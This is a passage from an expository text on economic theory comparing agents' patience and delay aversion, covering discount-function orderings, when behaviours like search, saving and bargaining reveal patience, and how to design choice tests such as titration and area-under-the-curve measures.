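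Whitmeyer proves that x dominates y exactly when every agent whose weights never rise with delay likes x at least as much as y. To see why, let β(t) be the agent's weight on period t, and let D(t) be x's running total minus y's after period t. If the last period is T, the difference in discounted value is the sum of (β(t) − β(t+1)) · D(t) over all earlier periods, plus β(T) · D(T). If x dominates y, none of these terms is negative. If x's running total is below y's at some date, an agent that weights all periods up to that date equally and ignores the rest prefers y. If x dominates y and both have the same overall total, going from x to y only moves reward to later dates.

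The agents' raw losses from such a move aren't directly comparable, because discounted values have no common scale. Doubling all of Ann's weights doubles her loss from every delay without changing any of her choices. Whitmeyer also objects that raw comparisons could rank two functions that start at 1 only if they were identical. However, the proof uses two streams with different totals, and the definition excludes such pairs. When the totals are equal, raw losses rank functions that start at 1 just as Whitmeyer's final definition does, so the reason to normalise is the lack of a common scale.

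In the final definition, Ann is more patient than Ben if, for all non-negative streams x and y with equal totals where x dominates y, her value for x divided by her value for y is no greater than the same ratio for Ben. In other words, a delay never costs her a larger share of the stream's value than it costs him. Theorem 3.8 turns this into a test. Ann is more patient exactly when, for every t,

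(β(t) − β(t+1)) / (α(t) − α(t+1)) ≥ β(0)/α(0).

If both functions start at 1, Ben's weight must drop by at least as much as Ann's at every step. To see that this condition is necessary, suppose we give both agents 1 now and a tiny reward at delay t, then postpone that reward by one period. The stream is worth about 1 to each agent, so the share of its value each loses is almost proportional to the drop in their weight at that step. The condition is also sufficient because, when it holds, the sum above shows that Ben loses at least as many units as Ann from any delay. His weights are also no higher than hers at any date, so the stream is worth no more to him than to her, and he loses at least as large a share of its value.

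Whitmeyer's order therefore compares absolute drops in weight, while the ratio order compares proportional drops. If Whitmeyer's order ranks one agent as more patient than another, the ratio order does too, because a drop that is at least as large, from a weight that is no higher, is also at least as large in proportion. The converse holds only if there are just two periods.

Exponential agents with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 show how quickly the two orders part.

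| Drop in weight between delays | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.0729 |
| Factor 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

With up to four periods, the agent with the factor of 0.9 is more patient in Whitmeyer's sense. A fifth period adds the last column, where 0.0625 is less than 0.0729, so the agents become incomparable. Suppose both expect 100 now and 10 at delay 3, and the 10 is postponed to delay 4. The agent with 0.9 loses 0.68 per cent of the stream's value and the agent with 0.5 loses 0.62 per cent. If the later reward is 50 instead, the agent with 0.5 loses more, 2.9 per cent compared with 2.7 per cent.

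### Does the infinite horizon count against the definition?

Whitmeyer's result that no two different exponential agents can be ranked over an infinite horizon follows from these drops. The drops of the agent with the lower factor shrink faster, so they eventually become smaller than the other agent's. More generally, over an infinite horizon the definition cannot rank any two different discount functions that start at 1 and fade to zero. The drops of any such function add up to 1, so if Ben's drop is at least as large as Ann's at every step, their drops must be equal at every step.

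One can defend the definition on the grounds that it captures a real difference between the agents. To stop the 10 from slipping from delay 3 to delay 4, the agent with a factor of 0.9 would pay up to 0.73 now, and the agent with 0.5 would pay only 0.625. At a price of 0.7, the supposedly impatient agent would accept the delay. Drazen Prelec (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Decreasing Impatience*, distinguishes wanting something sooner rather than later from wanting it at all, which helps explain this. The slope of the discount function at a given delay determines how much an agent would give to have a reward slightly sooner, while its height determines how much the agent would give to have the reward at all. Whitmeyer's order compares slopes, and the ratio order compares heights.

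But this tolerance comes from giving future rewards little weight. An agent that gave them almost no weight would hardly mind a delay between two future dates, but it would also give up almost nothing today for a later reward. If patience is readiness to give up early reward for later reward, this agent has very little. The infinite-horizon result therefore casts doubt on the definition as a measure of patience, rather than on the intuition that 0.9 is more patient than 0.5. The result holds for any two agents, because it follows from all the drops adding up to 1.

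Over a short, fixed horizon, the definition is still a sensible way to compare who loses the larger share. Whitmeyer shows that, for any finite number of periods and any discount factor for Ben, Ann ranks above him if her factor is close enough to 1. The factor she needs depends heavily on the horizon. If Ben's factor is 0.5, a factor of 0.92 is enough for Ann over five periods, but over ten periods hers has to be above 0.998.

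### The level of patience and its shape

The hyperbolic agent's required premium falls from 100 to 25 per cent over four steps, while the exponential agent's stays at 43 per cent. We can compare agents by how fast their premiums fall, but that is a different question from which agent is more patient.

Prelec calls an agent decreasingly impatient if pushing two rewards back by the same delay never makes the agent less willing to wait for the larger one. In his example, somebody prefers a free cinema ticket tonight to a ticket with popcorn next week, but prefers the ticket with popcorn in eleven weeks to the plain ticket in ten. An agent with a discount function is decreasingly impatient exactly when the logarithm of that function is convex. When time is divided into separate periods, this means the step ratio never falls.

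To compare two such agents, Prelec first finds, for each agent, a smaller reward and a larger, later one between which it is indifferent. The agent with 1/(1+t) is indifferent between 100 now and 200 at delay 1. Delaying the 100 by one period lowers its value to 50, and the agent is indifferent again when the 200 is delayed by two more periods, to delay 3. The agent with 1/(1+0.25t) is indifferent between 100 now and 125 at delay 1. If the 100 is delayed by one period, the 125 needs an added delay of only 1.25 periods to restore indifference. For any exponential agent, the two added delays are equal. One agent is more decreasingly impatient than another if the added delay for its larger reward is always at least as long as the other agent's. Since each agent has its own pair of amounts, neither its overall willingness to wait nor the curvature of its utility affects the result.

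*Measuring Decreasing and Increasing Impatience* (Rohde, 2018) turns these two indifferences into an index. Suppose the rewards start at delays s and t, and the earlier one is then delayed by a further σ and the later one by a further τ. The index is (τ − σ) / (σ(t − s)), which gives 1 for the agent with 1/(1+t), 0.25 for the one with 1/(1+0.25t) and 0 for an exponential agent. It approximates a measure that Prelec defined for smooth discount functions. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) writes this measure as −r′(t)/r(t), where r(t) is the discount rate at delay t and r′(t) its slope, so it is the proportional speed at which the discount rate falls. For the family (1+ht)^(−k/h), the discount rate is k/(1+ht) and the measure is h/(1+ht), so changing k scales the discount rate without affecting the measure.

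Prelec proves that two discount functions have the same shape in this sense exactly when one is a power of the other. The ratio order can always rank such a pair, because a function that falls with delay, raised to a power above 1, falls faster at every step. Agents with different shapes may come out in any arrangement:

| Pair of discount functions | More patient in the ratio order | More decreasingly impatient |
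|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t and 0.5^t | 0.9^t | Equal |
| 1/(1+t) and 1/(1+t)² | 1/(1+t) | Equal |
| 1/(1+t) and 0.7^t | Incomparable | 1/(1+t) |
| 1/(1+0.25t) and 0.7^t | 1/(1+0.25t) | 1/(1+0.25t) |
| 1/(1+0.25t) and 1/(1+t)² | 1/(1+0.25t) | 1/(1+t)² |

The shape comparison is also a partial order. Anchugina and colleagues compare (1+0.1t)^(−2) with a function that falls exponentially in the square root of the delay t. The second function's discount rate falls proportionally faster up to delay 10, and the first function's falls proportionally faster after that, so the two can't be ranked.

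Level and shape can also give different rankings when a group decides together. Anchugina and colleagues retell an example by Jackson and Yariv, in which a household adds up the discounted values of Constantine, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with a factor of 0.8. If each can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 19.5, so the household takes the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so it waits for the 15. The household's step ratios start at 0.65 and rise towards 0.8, so it is more patient than Constantine and less patient than Patience, but more decreasingly impatient than either. A single agent that is unsure which of the two factors applies and averages over them discounts in the same way.

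Researchers often measure the shape of a quasi-hyperbolic function by its extra penalty. Rohde and Prelec both point out that this penalty reflects both shape and level. For the function 0.7 × 0.95^t, multiplying by 0.7 has the same effect as about seven further periods of waiting, since 0.95^7 is about 0.7. If the per-period factor is 0.5 instead, the same penalty is equivalent to only about half a period, a far smaller departure from exponential discounting. Prelec measures shape for this family by the length of that extra wait, which is ln 0.7 divided by the logarithm of the per-period factor.

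The phrase "more decreasingly impatient" also has a second meaning. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, considers a good outcome that replaces a baseline for a stretch of time, and finds the midpoint at which an agent is indifferent between having the good outcome before it and having it after. Between delays 0 and 2, the midpoint is 0.95 for an exponential agent with a factor of 0.9 and 0.68 for one with a factor of 0.5. Webb calls the agent with the earlier midpoints more decreasingly impatient, which here is the agent with a factor of 0.5, whereas Prelec's criterion ranks the two equally. For smooth functions, Webb's relation is the ratio order in reverse. The first agent's midpoints are never later than the second's exactly when the weight the first gives to each moment, divided by the weight the second gives, never rises with delay. The midpoint test does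 not need rewards in linear units, because every comparison uses the same two outcomes and their utilities cancel.

Prelec singles out his own criterion because it tracks a particular mistake, which is ending up with a smaller, later reward when a larger, earlier one was on offer. Suppose an agent with the discount function 1/(1+t) can wait until date 3 and then choose between 100 at once and 180 at date 4. Today the agent prefers the 180, which is worth 36 to it, to the 100, which is worth 25. At date 3 it will take the 100, because the 180 will then be worth only 90. An agent that foresees this will accept an offer today of 170 at date 5, worth 28.3, even though 180 at date 4 is both larger and earlier. An agent that does not foresee it will turn down 105 at date 2, worth 35, because it expects to get the 180, and will end up with 100 at date 3. An exponential agent makes neither mistake.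 Prelec proves that agent A is more decreasingly impatient than agent B exactly when, at every combination of dates where suitable rewards could lead B into such a choice, suitable rewards could also lead A into one.

It is less clear how much this explains people's everyday lapses. In an experiment with real payments, Rohde found no correlation between the index and the self-control problems participants reported in daily life.

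## What a more patient agent will do, and when the prediction reverses

A behaviour can reveal which of two agents is more patient only if it moves in one direction as patience rises. Economists have proved this for several behaviours, including how long an agent searches, how much capital it holds and what share it wins in bargaining. Each result has conditions, and when they fail, the more patient agent may quit first.

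The proofs show that a more patient agent does at least as much of something as a less patient one. So if Ann does strictly more of it than Ben, he can't be more patient than she is, but the two may be incomparable.

### Searching and experimenting for longer

In a pure stopping problem, payoffs arrive over time, possibly at random, and the agent's only decision is when to quit. Quah and Strulovici prove that a more patient agent, as ranked by the ratio order, never quits earlier than a less patient agent with the same payoffs. The result requires that the agents can quit at any date without penalty.

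Suppose quitting pays nothing and Ben is less patient than Ann. Let R(t) be the value that Ben, at the outset, gives to the payoffs from date t until he quits. R(t) is never negative, because he would otherwise have quit by then. Let ρ(t) be Ann's discount function divided by Ben's, which starts at 1 and never falls. If Ann follows Ben's plan, it is worth

R(0) + (ρ(1) − ρ(0)) · R(1) + (ρ(2) − ρ(1)) · R(2) + …

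to her. No term after the first is negative, so the plan is worth at least as much to her as to him. The same argument applies at every later date, so she goes on whenever he does.

When searching for an offer, a more patient agent should hold out for a higher value and see more offers on average. Suppose an agent with linear utility pays 1 per period to see an offer in the next period, and every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should accept only offers of at least 60.4 and will see about 2.5 offers on average. With a factor of 0.6, it should accept anything above 32.1 and will see about 1.5. The more patient agent should still search longer if search costs change, if the agent learns about the market along the way, or if it can return to earlier offers.

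A more patient agent is also more willing to experiment. Suppose a familiar machine pays 5 per period. A new one has a 30 per cent chance of paying 10 every period and otherwise pays nothing, and one trial reveals which. The trial costs 2 on average, since the new machine's expected payoff is 3, but it gives a 30 per cent chance of an extra 5 in every later period. An agent with linear utility should try the new machine only if its discount factor is at least 0.571. With several new machines whose payoffs are unrelated, the more patient agent spends at least as long on each one.

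### Fixed exit dates and costly endings

The prediction requires that agents be free to quit at any date. Quah and Strulovici illustrate this with a project that pays A, then −B, then C in successive periods. Suppose these payoffs are 10, −15 and 20, Ben's discount factor is 0.5 and Ann's is 0.9. If they can quit at any time, both take the 10. Ben then quits because the remaining payoffs, valued as of the next period, are worth −15 + 0.5 × 20 = −5 to him. Ann stays because they are worth −15 + 0.9 × 20 = 3 to her.

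Now suppose the project ends after the −15, and anyone who starts it must finish it. Ben accepts because it is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 to him, but Ann refuses because it is worth 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 to her. She gives more weight to the later loss, and she can no longer avoid it by leaving early.

Costs of quitting can also reverse the prediction. *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (2010), an earlier version of Quah and Strulovici's paper, describes a chore that gets worse with time. Suppose it costs 100 now and 10 per cent more with each period of delay, and the agent must do it by period 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, putting it off by one period raises its present cost to 104.5, so the agent does it at once. With a factor of 0.8, the same delay lowers its present cost to 88, so the agent puts it off until the deadline. Amartya Sen made the related point that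 a more patient agent may stop pollution sooner.

The prediction can also fail if an agent's discounting depends on events. Suppose a project pays −1, then −2, and finally either 21 or −4 with equal probability. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 per period values it at 0.125 and accepts. A second agent uses the same weights, except that its weight on the last period is 1/2 instead of 1/4 if the payoff is −4. The second agent is at least as patient whatever happens, but it values the project at −0.375 and refuses, because it puts extra weight on the last period only when that period brings a loss. Quah and Strulovici restore the prediction by assuming, roughly, that the more patient agent's extra weight on the future is larger when payoffs are higher.

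### When the agent also chooses its effort

A jobseeker decides how hard to search as well as which offers to accept. DellaVigna and Paserman (2005), in *Job Search and Impatience*, point out that impatient workers search less intensively, which prolongs unemployment, but also accept lower wages, which shortens it. Among workers who discount exponentially and are patient enough, the effect on wages dominates, so greater impatience means finding work sooner, whereas among those who discount hyperbolically it means finding work later. In two large data sets that followed workers over time, more impatient workers searched less and left unemployment more slowly, and the lowest wage they would accept was unrelated to their impatience.

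Quah and Strulovici construct a case in which a more patient agent finishes a project sooner because it works faster. An agent travels along a road from 0 to 10 at speed 1 or 2. Up to point 1, it earns 1 per unit of time at the slow speed and loses 0.01 at the fast speed. From 1 to 10, it earns a larger amount at either speed, and beyond 10 it loses that amount. Every agent therefore travels slowly from 1 to 10 and quits at 10, so agents differ only in how fast they travel from 0 to 1.

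If the larger amount is 3, an agent with a discount rate of 5 per unit of time travels slowly for most of the first stretch and quits after about 9.9 units of time. An agent with a rate of 0.5 hurries to the better stretch and quits after 9.5. An agent with a rate of 0.1 loses so little by reaching the better stretch later that it goes slowly and quits after 10. The length of the project falls and then rises with patience, so we cannot use it to rank these agents by patience.

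Comparing the agents in the same situation is still valid if that situation contains everything about the past that matters for the future and quitting never carries a penalty. The more patient agent then continues in every situation where the less patient one would. An experimenter should therefore put both agents in the same situation and see which one quits, instead of timing them from the start.

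Total time becomes a valid measure again under a stronger condition. Suppose a single number that changes continuously, such as a firm's performance, describes the situation, and a higher number means higher payoffs whatever the agent does. If the payoff from quitting is zero, the more patient agent keeps the number at least as high and quits no earlier. For example, shareholders with a lower discount rate delay bankruptcy longer, even if they can also spend money to improve the firm.

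### Capital and saving

Benoît and Ok compare two countries that start with the same capital and technology and divide their output between consumption and investment in every period. If returns to investment don't increase with scale and each country's marginal utility falls as consumption rises, the less delay-averse country always has at least as much capital as the other.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the less delay averse country, A, has less capital than country B for the first time. In the period before, A had at least as much capital as B but invested less, so it consumed more. Because A invested less, its last unit of investment earned at least as high a return. At an optimum, this return equals the country's marginal rate of substitution between the two periods. At any given consumption levels, A's rate is no higher than B's, so A's rate can equal its return only if A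 also consumes more than B in the next period. A then has less capital and consumes more, so it invests less again, and the argument repeats. But B could have copied A's consumption from then on and consumed more in every period, so B's plan was not optimal.

The result fails if the other country is merely more impatient, a condition that compares the countries only on flat baselines. In Benoît and Ok's counterexample, each country has a fixed stock to eat, and whatever it doesn't eat carries over unchanged. With a discount factor d and power utility of curvature σ, the best plan is to keep a share d^(1/σ) of the remaining stock each period. A country with d = 0.5 and σ = 1/4 keeps 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent, while a more impatient country with d = 0.3 and σ = 1/2 keeps 0.3², or 9 per cent.

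The country with the discount factor of 0.3 is more impatient, but it always has more cake left. Consumption falls steeply in this problem, so the baseline is far from flat. The country's more strongly curved utility gives it a strong reason to avoid very small later helpings, and this outweighs its preference for early reward.

Quah and Strulovici prove a version of the capital result with random shocks to production. If two agents have the same utility function, the more patient one has at least as much capital at every date. The only other requirement is that payoffs rise with capital, and the result allows increasing returns to scale.

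### A smaller share in bargaining

In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two players take turns to propose how to divide a pie, and each rejection costs a period of delay. Let x be the share that player 1 demands when proposing, and y the share that player 2 demands. Each proposal leaves the other player just willing to accept:

α · u(x) = u(1 − y) and δ · w(y) = w(1 − x),

where u and α are player 1's utility function and discount factor, and w and δ are player 2's. If both players have linear utility and a factor of 0.9, player 1 moves first and gets 52.6 per cent.

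Alvin Roth showed in 1985 that a player's share falls if its utility function becomes more concave. If player 1 has square-root utility instead, with the same factor of 0.9, its share drops to 36.9 per cent. Roth took this to mean that risk aversion is a disadvantage in bargaining, though the model contains no risk. Benoît and Ok attribute the smaller share to delay aversion, since the more concave player is also more delay averse when choosing between dated rewards. They prove that greater delay aversion of this kind never raises a player's share.

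The discount factor alone would give the wrong prediction. With square-root utility and a factor of 0.92, player 1 gets 42 per cent, which is less than a player with linear utility and a factor of 0.9 gets. Benoît and Ok's proof assumes that the players know each other's preferences and that both utility functions are concave. A fair comparison must also keep the opponent and the order of moves the same.

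### Cooperation in repeated games

Suppose two players earn 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 5. If each would punish a defection by defecting forever, each chooses between the payoff streams (3, 3, 3, …) and (5, 1, 1, …). A player with exponential discounting and linear utility cooperates if its discount factor is at least 0.5.

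Defecting gives a player higher payoffs than cooperating up to some date and lower payoffs after it, so any player who prefers to cooperate still does after becoming less delay averse. Benoît and Ok use this argument to prove that an equilibrium path, from which no player gains by deviating alone, remains an equilibrium path when the players become less delay averse. The proof needs neither a discount function nor separable preferences, but players whose preferences change over time must be able to commit to their strategies at the start.

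The result requires that a player who has become less delay averse earn at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to, in every period of the path. Otherwise, the payoff streams from cooperating and deviating may cross more than once. Sylvain Sorin showed in 1986 that, in that case, an equilibrium payoff stream can stop being an equilibrium when exponential players' discount factors rise. If the players are exponential and the same outcome recurs in every round, becoming less impatient is enough for the result to hold.

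Cooperation is nevertheless a weak test of patience. Defecting forever is an equilibrium however patient the players are, so defection may only show that each player expects the other to defect.

Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, study quasi-hyperbolic players, whose weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. They define an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). An exponential discounter with this factor would value a constant stream the same as the quasi-hyperbolic player does. In the game above, quasi-hyperbolic players can sustain cooperation if their effective discount factor is at least 0.5. For β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, it is 0.93. In other games, however, raising β or δ can remove payoffs that players could sustain before. This cannot happen if holding each other to the minmax payoff is an equilibrium of a single round, as in the Prisoner's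 Dilemma.

### Agents that foresee their own changes of mind

Prelec's agent plans to wait for the 180 but takes the 100 when the time comes. It is time-inconsistent, meaning that its ranking of two options changes merely because time has passed. An agent that restarts the same discount function each period avoids this only if the function is exponential. A naive agent makes the plan that is best from today's point of view, wrongly expects to follow it, and makes a new plan next period. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and does what is best today given those choices. An agent that can commit makes one plan at the start and keeps to it.

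Suppose an agent gives full weight to the present and a weight of 1/2 to every later period. It can take a reward of 10 now, 15 next period or 24 the period after that. Today these are worth 10, 7.5 and 12, so a naive agent plans to wait for the 24. But next period it takes the 15, because the 24 is then worth only 12. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 10, since the 15 is worth only 7.5 to it now.

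If the amounts are the costs of a task, the naive agent plans to do the task next period. When that period comes, it puts the task off again and ends up with a cost of 24. The sophisticated agent expects this and does the task now, at a cost of 10. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin found this pattern for present-biased people in general. Naive people put off tasks with immediate costs and take immediate rewards too soon. Sophistication reduces procrastination but makes people take rewards even sooner.

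Quah and Strulovici show that in a pure stopping problem where quitting yields no payoff, a sophisticated agent never quits later than a naive one with the same discount function. Comparing a naive agent with a sophisticated one therefore confounds patience with self-knowledge.

### A tree that the more delay averse agent cuts later

Benoît and Ok ask when an agent will cut down a growing tree. The tree is worth 10 now, 21 in period 1 and 33 from period 2 onwards. The two agents they compare have linear utility and no other income. The milder agent's weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/5 for delays of 0, 1 and 2 periods, and the harsher agent's are 1, 1/2 and 1/10. The harsher agent's weights fall by a larger proportion at every step, so it is more delay averse.

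| Value of cutting the tree | Now | In period 1 | In period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder agent, deciding now | 10 | 14 | 6.6 |
| Milder agent, deciding in period 1 | – | 21 | 22 |
| Harsher agent, deciding now | 10 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Harsher agent, deciding in period 1 | – | 21 | 16.5 |

The milder agent would most like to cut the tree in period 1. If it is sophisticated, it knows that in period 1 it will prefer to wait for the 33 in period 2. That 33 is worth 6.6 today, less than the 10 it gets by cutting now, so it cuts at once. The harsher agent knows that if it waits, it will cut in period 1. This is worth 10.5 today, so it waits. The more delay averse agent cuts later because it can trust itself not to wait past period 1.

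This reversal occurs only if the agents are sophisticated. If both agents could commit, both would cut in period 1. If both were naive, the milder agent would cut in period 2 and the harsher one in period 1, as their ranking predicts.

It also requires an unusual kind of discounting. Benoît and Ok call an agent present-biased if, whenever it prefers the earlier of two future gains, it still prefers that gain when both are one period closer. For separable preferences, this is equivalent to decreasing impatience in Prelec's sense, and exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents all meet the definition. The milder agent is not present-biased, because its step ratios fall from 2/3 to 3/10. It prefers the 21 to the 33 today but switches to the 33 in period 1.

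To see why present bias prevents the reversal, suppose a sophisticated, present-biased agent cuts the tree today and would otherwise cut it at date T. It must prefer cutting today to cutting at T. If it preferred some date between the two to today, it would also prefer that date to T, and because of present bias it would still prefer cutting then to waiting until T when the date arrived. It would therefore cut before T, which contradicts the assumption that T is the next cutting date. So the agent prefers today to every date up to T.

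A more delay averse agent shares all these preferences, so it will not leave the tree standing today and then cut it by T. Repeating the argument from T onwards rules out all later dates, so the more delay averse agent cuts no later than the other. Only the less delay averse agent has to be present-biased. The argument assumes that neither agent is ever indifferent between two dates.

Quah and Strulovici find a similar reversal in a project that pays 1, then −10, then 0.1 in each of 101 periods. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the 1 and quits. A second agent discounts the same way today but will stop discounting next period. It refuses to start because it knows it would then complete the project, paying 10 to collect 10.1, and with today's discounting the completed project is worth about −3.95. Quah and Strulovici prove that the more patient of two sophisticated agents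 quits no earlier if both are present-biased and quitting pays nothing.

Benoît and Ok's Proposition 3 and a sentence in the introduction to Quah and Strulovici's 2013 paper state these conclusions backwards. The proofs show that the more delay averse agent cuts no later and the more patient agent quits no earlier.

All these predictions also assume that agents judge future payoffs well. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) studies perfectly patient agents who have to estimate those payoffs, and whose errors can make them look impatient.

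The table lists what each behaviour shows if both agents face the same problem.

| Behaviour | What it shows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ann searches or experiments for longer than Ben | Ben is not more patient in the ratio order | Same utility; free to quit at any date; quitting costs nothing; effort fixed; both time-consistent, both naive, or both sophisticated and present-biased |
| Ann goes on in a situation where Ben quits | Ben is not more patient in the ratio order | Same utility; quitting costs nothing; the situation contains everything relevant about the past; both time-consistent; effort may vary |
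| Ann puts off a worsening chore for longer than Ben | Ann is not more patient in the ratio order | Same costs and deadline; both time-consistent or able to commit |
| Ann holds more capital than Ben | Ann is not more delay averse | Same starting capital and technology; no increasing returns; falling marginal utility; both time-consistent or able to commit |
| Ann wins a larger share than Ben in bargaining | Ann is not more delay averse on dated rewards | Alternating offers; same opponent and order of moves; concave utility; known preferences |
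| Ann prefers to keep cooperating where Ben would defect | Ann is not more delay averse | Same threatened punishment; cooperation never pays less than the minmax payoff |
| Ann cuts a growing tree later than Ben | Ann is not more delay averse | Both able to commit, both naive, or both sophisticated and present-biased |

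## Designing a choice test that ranks two agents

How long an agent searches or how much it saves reveals its patience only if several conditions hold. Choices between dated rewards require fewer conditions, because an experimenter can set the amounts and dates and find out how much larger a later reward must be for each agent to wait. These extra amounts rank the agents by Benoît and Ok's ordering on dated rewards.

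### The required-premium test

If Ann is indifferent between 100 now and 112 in three months, her required premium is 12 per cent. Ben is more delay averse than Ann on dated rewards exactly when his required premium is at least as large as hers for every earlier amount and every pair of dates.

This follows from Benoît and Ok's definition. Take an amount a at date s and a later date t. Let A be the amount at t that Ann finds as good as a at s, and let B be the corresponding amount for Ben. Both prefer more to less, so Ann takes the earlier reward if the later one is below A and waits if it is above A. Ben switches at B.

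If B is at least A, Ben turns down every later reward that Ann turns down, as the definition requires. If B is below A, Ann takes the earlier reward and Ben waits when the later reward is between B and A, which the definition rules out. The definition therefore holds for these dates and this amount exactly when B ≥ A, and it must hold for all dates and amounts.

Continuity guarantees that a switching point exists whenever some later amount is large enough to make the agent wait. If no amount is large enough, we can treat the premium as infinite, and the argument still works. The argument doesn't require a discount function or separable preferences.

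When time is divided into periods, testing neighbouring dates is enough in principle, as long as we test every amount. Suppose Ann is indifferent between 100 now and 110 next period, and between 110 next period and 125 the period after. She is then indifferent between 100 now and 125 in two periods. If Ben needs at least as much as Ann to wait at each step, he needs at least 125 to wait both periods. In practice, small errors add up over many steps, so it is better to test long delays directly.

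We can also vary the delay and keep the amounts fixed. Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, asked Americans whether they would prefer, for example, $50 in one month or $100 in t months, for a range of values of t. If both agents prefer any given reward sooner, Ben is more delay averse on dated rewards exactly when the longest wait he will accept is never longer than Ann's. This version suits rewards that come only in fixed sizes.

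### The procedure

1. Fix the outcome and the baseline. Both agents choose between amounts of the same thing, and nothing else arrives at any date.
2. Choose several earlier amounts and several pairs of dates, including pairs where both dates are in the future. They should span the range that the conclusion is meant to cover.
3. Find each agent's indifference point for every amount and pair of dates.
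4. Compare the two agents' premiums point by point.
5. Return one of four verdicts. Ann is more patient if Ben's premium is larger somewhere and smaller nowhere, and Ben is more patient in the opposite case. They are incomparable if each has the larger premium somewhere. If the premiums agree to within the precision of the test, it has found no difference.

If the agents' other income matters to the question, we can repeat the same steps with a different baseline, and the result then applies to the baselines tested. *Measuring Preferences Over Intertemporal Profiles* (Sun, 2023) shows how to find indifference points between streams with two payments. One list of choices compares a fixed €20 at each of two dates with a single later payment that falls from €60 to €20. The method assumes only that utility is continuous and rises with each payment.

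The usual way to carry out the third step is titration, in which each choice determines the next offer. Suppose Ann needs 126 in six months to give up 100 now, and we know only that this amount lies between 100 and 200. We offer 150 and she waits, so we try 125 and she takes the 100. She then waits for 137.5 and for 131.25. After four choices, we know her indifference point is between 125 and 131.25, and each further choice halves the gap.

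Many researchers vary the earlier reward instead. *Introducing conjoint analysis method into delayed lotteries studies* describes a procedure in which an immediate offer of $2,500 falls to $1,250 if the participant takes it and rises to $3,750 if the participant prefers the delayed option. The indifference point is the mean of the last two immediate offers. The agent with the lower indifference point is less patient.

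If agents really receive what they choose, titration gives them a reason to misreport. Ann might turn down the 150, hoping for a higher offer. Cheung (2024) reports in *Time Preference* that some economists distrust titration for this reason. They often use a choice list instead, which fixes all the offers in advance and pays out one choice at random.

Matching, which means asking directly for the indifference amount, takes a single question. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues found in *How to measure time preferences* that people understood choices more easily than matching, and that choices better predicted behaviour such as smoking. But the size and order of the offers influenced the answers, so both agents should see the same offers in the same order, or in several random orders.

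### Two agents whose premiums cross

The table shows invented indifference points for Ann and Ben. Each number is the later reward that the agent finds as good as 100 now.

| Delay of the later reward, in months | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 104 | 112 | 126 | 158 | 250 |
| Ben | 115 | 128 | 142 | 165 | 205 |

Ben needs a larger premium than Ann to accept delays of up to 12 months, but Ann needs the larger premium at 24 months. Ann waits when the choice is 100 now or 110 in a month, while Ben takes the 100. Ben waits when the choice is 100 now or 220 in 24 months, while Ann takes the 100. Neither ranks as more patient than the other on dated rewards, so neither does under Benoît and Ok's two stricter orderings.

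The table shows that Ann is more patient over horizons of up to a year, but only for choices in which the earlier reward is 100 now. Ann is indifferent between 126 in month 6 and 158 in month 12, because both are as good to her as 100 now. Her premium for waiting those six months is therefore 25 per cent. Ben is indifferent between 142 in month 6 and 165 in month 12, a premium of only 16 per cent. If their premiums don't depend on the size of the reward, Ben is more willing to wait from month 6 to month 12. The next question to ask both agents is how much they need in month 12 to give up 100 in month 6.

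The answers already show that Ben is more patient than Ann over the second year. Suppose both can have 160 in month 12 or 230 in month 24. Ann takes the 160, because she values 158 in month 12 as much as 250 in month 24. Ben waits for the 230, because he values 205 in month 24 as much as 165 in month 12.

### The area under the discounting curve

Psychologists often summarise an agent's indifference points in one number, the area under the discounting curve, which Myerson, Green and Warusawitharana proposed in 2001. The steps appear in *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage*, a study that used the measure on rewards of up to €40:

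1. Divide each delay by the longest delay, and each immediate equivalent by the amount of the later reward.
2. Plot the results as points, with delay on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, and join them with straight lines.
3. Add up the areas of the trapezoids under the lines. Between delays x₁ and x₂ with values y₁ and y₂, the area is (x₂ − x₁)(y₁ + y₂)/2.

The curve usually starts from a value of 1 at delay 0. The area under it lies between 0 and 1, and a larger area means less discounting.

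If Ann's premiums don't depend on the size of the reward, she values a reward due in 24 months at 100/250, or 0.40, of its amount. Calculating the other points the same way gives areas of 0.66 for Ann and 0.64 for Ben, so Ann appears slightly more patient. If we add a delay of 48 months, at which Ann needs 625 and Ben needs 260, the areas become 0.47 for Ann and 0.54 for Ben, so Ben appears more patient. The order of the areas depends on the longest delay the researcher happened to include.

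If one agent requires a larger premium at every tested delay, its curve is lower everywhere, so the area ranks the two agents correctly. When the curves cross, the area is misleading because it still ranks one agent as more patient.

Most tasks space delays further apart as they get longer, which gives the longest delays a disproportionate share of the area (Borges and colleagues, 2016, *An alternative approach to calculating Area‐Under‐the‐Curve (AUC) in delay discounting research*). In Ann's graph, the trapezoid between months 12 and 24 covers half the width.

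One remedy is to plot the logarithm of the delay. Another is to plot only its rank in the list, which discards the lengths of the delays. In an example from the software guide *Computing area under the curve (AUC)*, the same indifference points give an area of 0.03 on the original scale, 0.50 on the logarithmic scale and 0.47 with ranks. With either remedy, the area also depends heavily on whether the researcher adds a point at delay 0. *Clarifications for calculating area under the curve for discounting data* finds that authors do not routinely report this choice, so areas from different studies may not be comparable.

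### The direct method

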